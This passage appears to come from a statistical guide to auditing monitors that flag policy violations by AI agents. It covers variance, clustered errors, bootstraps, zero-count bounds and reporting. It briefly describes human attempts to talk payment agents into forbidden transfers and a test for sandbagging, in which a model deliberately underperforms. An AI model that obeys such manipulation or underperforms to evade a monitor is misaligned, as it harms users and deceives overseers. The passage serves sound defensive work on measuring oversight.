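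A small pilot gives rough values for all three. M is half the rate at which two readings of one output disagree. W + M is half the rate at which two runs of one task disagree, with one verdict each. All three add up to p(1 − p), where p is the flag rate. If the two disagreement rates are 4% and 20%, and the flag rate is 20%, then M = 0.02, W = 0.08 and B = 0.06. Different ways of spending 1,000 agent runs then give these standard errors:

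| Tasks | Runs per task | Verdicts per run | Standard error of the flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 3.6 points |

New tasks help most because they reduce every term. But an audit with one run per task can't measure verdict stability, so at least some tasks need repeats. New tasks can also be expensive to build. If a task costs c_T, a run c_R and a verdict c_V, the cheapest design for a given precision has

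K = √(W·c_T / (B·c_R)) and J = √(M·c_R / (W·c_V))

With the variances above, and costs of $20 per task, $1 per run and 10 cents per verdict, the best design has about five runs per task and one or two verdicts per run.

B drops out of the standard error if the audited tasks are the only ones the agent will ever face. The standard error is then 1.0 points for 1,000 runs split equally among the tasks, with one verdict per run.

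A large data set on payment agents suggests that B can dominate. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 human-written attempts to talk agents built on 14 models into sending money. Most attacks ran both with and without an authorization check, a program that blocks payments the policy forbids. Across 68,970 matched pairs of runs, the agents requested a payment in about 37% of runs, but the two runs differed in whether the agent requested one in only 1.77% of pairs. By the pilot arithmetic, differences between runs account for about 4% of the variance, so repeating each attack would have added little precision.

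That share may be higher elsewhere. The pairs mix policy levels with very different request rates, and almost all the requests came from one level, where the listed temperature was only 0.3. Even if every disagreement occurred at that level, differences between runs would explain about 12% of the variance there. The figures also describe the agents' requests, not a monitor's verdicts.

Verdicts can also use many tokens. Two judges used 47.4% of the input and output tokens in *APort Vault*, so one verdict used nearly half as many tokens as one run. With that ratio and the variances above, the formula gives less than one verdict per run, so rereading a subset is enough.

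Estimating the detection rate requires a much larger audit than estimating the flag rate because only violating runs count. If the monitor catches 80% of violations, 100 independent violating runs give a standard error of 4 percentage points. If 1% of runs contain violations, the auditor would need about 10,000 runs to collect 100 violating ones.

### Standard errors for repeated runs

Ten runs of one task usually tell an auditor less than single runs of ten tasks. The ordinary standard error treats them as equal and is therefore often too small. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which group related results. With N runs in total and a score s of 0 or 1 for each, the formula is approximately

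SE = (1/N) · √( Σ over tasks [ Σ over the task's runs (s − s̄) ]² )

where s̄ is the average over all runs. If runs of one task tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up before squaring, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller got a clustered error of 1.34 points where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. A Python library described in *evalci* (2026) implements the calculation.

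To estimate the detection rate, the auditor applies the formula to violating runs only. For example, an audit might have 60 violating runs, with 40 from one task and one each from 20 other tasks. If the monitor catches all 40 from the first task and ten of the other 20, the detection rate is 83%. The ordinary standard error is 4.8 percentage points, but the clustered standard error is 12.0 because two thirds of the runs come from a single task. Even the clustered error is unreliable when so few tasks account for most of the data.

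More complicated scores need a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *Monitoring Monitorability* used a two-level version, which Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) adapted in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In an audit it works like this:

1. Draw as many tasks as the audit contained, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
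2. For each task drawn, resample its runs in the same way.
3. Recalculate the detection rate, repeating any filtering or threshold-setting that used the data.
4. Do this thousands of times and take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

When the tasks are a sample from a larger population, the two-level bootstrap tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide. Each task's observed average already contains noise from its runs, and resampling the runs adds some of that noise again. For the design with 200 tasks and five runs each, the standard error would be about 2.2 points instead of the true 2.0. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of monitors that look for errors in reasoning, avoids this by resampling its 79 questions and keeping all the outputs for each one. If the audited tasks are the whole deployment, the auditor should instead keep the tasks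 fixed and resample only the runs.

Choosing the alert threshold again in each resample can make the confidence interval for a detection rate much wider. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) did this in 2,000 resamples, with a false positive limit of 10%. For one monitoring set-up, no threshold met the limit in 12% of the resamples. The paper counted the detection rate in those resamples as zero, so the confidence interval reached down to zero. An interval calculated with a fixed threshold would not have reflected the risk that no threshold meets the limit.

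### Choosing tasks without choosing noise

An auditor may want to spend most of the budget on tasks where the agent sometimes violates. If the auditor uses the same runs to select those tasks and to estimate their violation rates, the estimates will be too high. For example, if 1,000 tasks each have a 1% violation rate and are run ten times, about 96 will show at least one violation. The observed rate on those 96 will average about 10.5%, although their true rate is still 1%. Estimating the rates from new runs of the selected tasks would remove this error.

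OpenAI had a similar problem with its intervention evaluations, which originally kept every question where a hint appeared to have a positive effect. When a hint has no effect, chance puts roughly half the estimates above zero, so the monitor's score included many cases where there was nothing to detect.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues published a new filter in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. For each question, they take 30 samples with the hint and 30 without, and split each set into groups of 18 and 12. A question qualifies if the hint's effect in the groups of 18 exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They then score the monitor on the groups of 12 if the effect there is also positive. If fewer than 10% of questions qualify, they don't report a score.

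The new filter changed how Guan and colleagues interpreted a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. With the filter, too few questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, and they attribute the apparent fall to noise.

The filter also discards many real effects. With 18 samples per condition, a hint that raises the rate of an answer from 40% to 60% would qualify only about a quarter of the time. The surviving questions therefore overrepresent strong effects, which may be easier or harder for a monitor to detect. Bürger and colleagues took 1,000 samples per condition for selection and another 1,000 for scoring, and required an effect of more than 8 points. To reduce computation, they first took only 200 samples without the attribute under test and dropped cases with an estimated effect below 3 points.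 This usually reduced computation by a factor of two to five, while discarding at most about 9% of cases whose true effect was exactly 8 points.

Screening is riskier in an audit because rare violations matter. A task with a 1% violation rate will show no violations in 20 pilot runs 82% of the time. An auditor who drops every task without a pilot violation will estimate detection only where violations are common. The auditor can keep the other tasks represented by rerunning a random sample of them and giving those runs extra weight.

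### When the audit finds no violations

If an agent violates in a share a of runs, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − a)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. But if all 300 are identical greedy runs of one task, they count as one observation. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% for the share of similar tasks on which the greedy run contains a violation. The runs also provide no bound for an agent deployed at a higher temperature. If the auditor had sampled 300 independent runs at the deployment settings, the 1% bound would hold for that task, but not for other tasks.

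Most audits fall between these extremes. With K runs on each task and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, N runs are equivalent to about N / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent runs. For 30 tasks with ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound is 5.5%. An auditor who has seen no violations can't estimate ρ, so it is more cautious to count tasks instead of runs, which gives a bound of about 10%.

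In *APort Vault*, the agents' listed temperatures were those of the original live competition, from 0.8 at the first policy level to 0.1 at the fifth, and the judges ran at temperature 0. At the three middle levels, where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the agents made no forbidden payments in 69,297 runs with the authorization check. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 3/69,297, or 0.0043%, on the rate of forbidden payments. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions, each by one participant, so Uchibeke took the cautious approach of counting sessions instead. This gives a bound of 3/790, or 0.38%, which is nearly 90 times higher.

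In the runs without the check, all 140 forbidden payments came from just 24 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Strictly, the 0.38% is an upper limit on the share of sessions that lead to any forbidden payment. It limits the rate per run only if sessions contribute similar numbers of runs.

The zero also reflects the authorization check more than the agents, because the check blocks forbidden recipients whatever the agent requests. Some agents, such as GPT-6 Astra, accept no temperature setting, so they can't have run at the listed temperatures. Each combination of attack, model and condition ran only once. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but released the data so that others can recount the payments.

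The study can also score the judges, because payment records show which transfers took place. Grok 4.6 caught 99.1% of the confirmed transfers and Mistral Medium 3.5 caught 64.4%. Mistral missed 3,356, so there were about 9,400 transfers in total, but only 140 of them were forbidden payments at the three middle levels. Most of the others apparently came from a level whose prompt told the agent to try a payment it had no permission to make, or from one that allowed any recipient. The two detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well either judge would catch a payment to a forbidden recipient.

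The same bound applies to missed violations. If a monitor catches 20 out of 20 independent violations, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 86%.

### Reweighting runs from other settings

An auditor who already has runs at the wrong settings may be able to reweight them. The weight of a run is its probability under the deployment settings divided by its probability under the audit settings:

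w = Π (deployment probability of token / audit probability of token)

with each probability conditional on the text so far. Tool responses cancel out if the tools behave the same way in both cases. The estimated detection rate is the total weight of the violations that the monitor caught divided by the total weight of all violations.

In the two-option example, the agent violates 5% of the time at T = 1 and about 0.28% at T = 0.5. To predict T = 0.5 from 1,000 runs at T = 1, the auditor gives each of the 50 violating runs a weight of 0.055 and each harmless run a weight of 1.05. The violating runs then count as 2.8 out of 1,000, which matches the 0.28% rate at T = 0.5.

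Reweighting can't recover tokens that top-p removed from the audit. If the audit used a top-p of 0.9 and the deployment uses 1, a violation that starts with a removed token never appears in the audit, so there is no run to reweight. An audit at a top-p of 1 can in principle predict a deployment at 0.9, because runs containing tokens that the deployment would remove get a weight of zero. But if each token in the audit independently has a 1% chance of being one that the deployment would remove, only about 0.004% of 1,000-token runs keep any weight.

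Weighted estimates become unreliable for long runs, even when both settings allow every token. Each token multiplies a run's weight by a slightly different number, so after many tokens a few runs carry almost all the weight. For log-normal weights, the effective sample size is about e^(−V) times the number of runs, where V is the variance of the log weight. If tokens are independent and each adds 0.01 to V, the effective sample is 37% of the runs after 100 tokens. After 1,000 tokens it is 0.0045%, so 10,000 runs give an effective sample of less than one run.

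A small change in temperature can produce that much variance. Moving from T = 1 to T = 0.9 multiplies differences between log-probabilities by 1.11, so a variance of 0.01 requires the sampled tokens' log-probabilities to have a standard deviation of only about 0.9 at each position. Reweighting may therefore work for a short answer or a single decision, but rarely for a whole agent run. The auditor also needs the probability of every token, including reasoning tokens, and many hosted models don't provide these probabilities. For most agents, new runs at the deployment settings are the better option.

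### What the audit report should state

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k, and report reasoning effort with their results. The Network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, also recommends running several trials per item and keeping complete logs for both the tested model and any judge. The document mainly covers capability tests and excludes agent evaluations and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, though it notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

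The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, uses statistical models to estimate uncertainty and split the variance in benchmark results into its sources.

For an audit of a monitor, readers need enough detail to judge whether the detection rate applies to their deployment:

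- **Agent settings:** the exact model version, provider, test dates, system prompt, tools, temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort and output limit. The report should state which values the auditor chose, which were defaults and which the provider may have ignored.
- **Deployment settings:** the same list for the deployed agent, with the share of runs at each combination and any values the auditor couldn't confirm.
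- **Monitor settings:** its model version, instructions, temperature, reasoning effort and alert threshold, and whether it read the agent's full reasoning, a summary or only actions.
- **Sample:** how the auditor chose the tasks, with the numbers of tasks, runs per task and verdicts per run, and any runs excluded.
- **Accuracy:** the violation rate, detection rate and false positive rate, each with its counts and a clustered interval, for every combination of settings as well as the weighted total. The report should also explain how the auditor identified violations.
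- **Stability:** how often two runs of one task got different verdicts, and how often two readings of one output did.
- **Zero counts:** the upper bound, and the number of independent tasks or sessions behind it.
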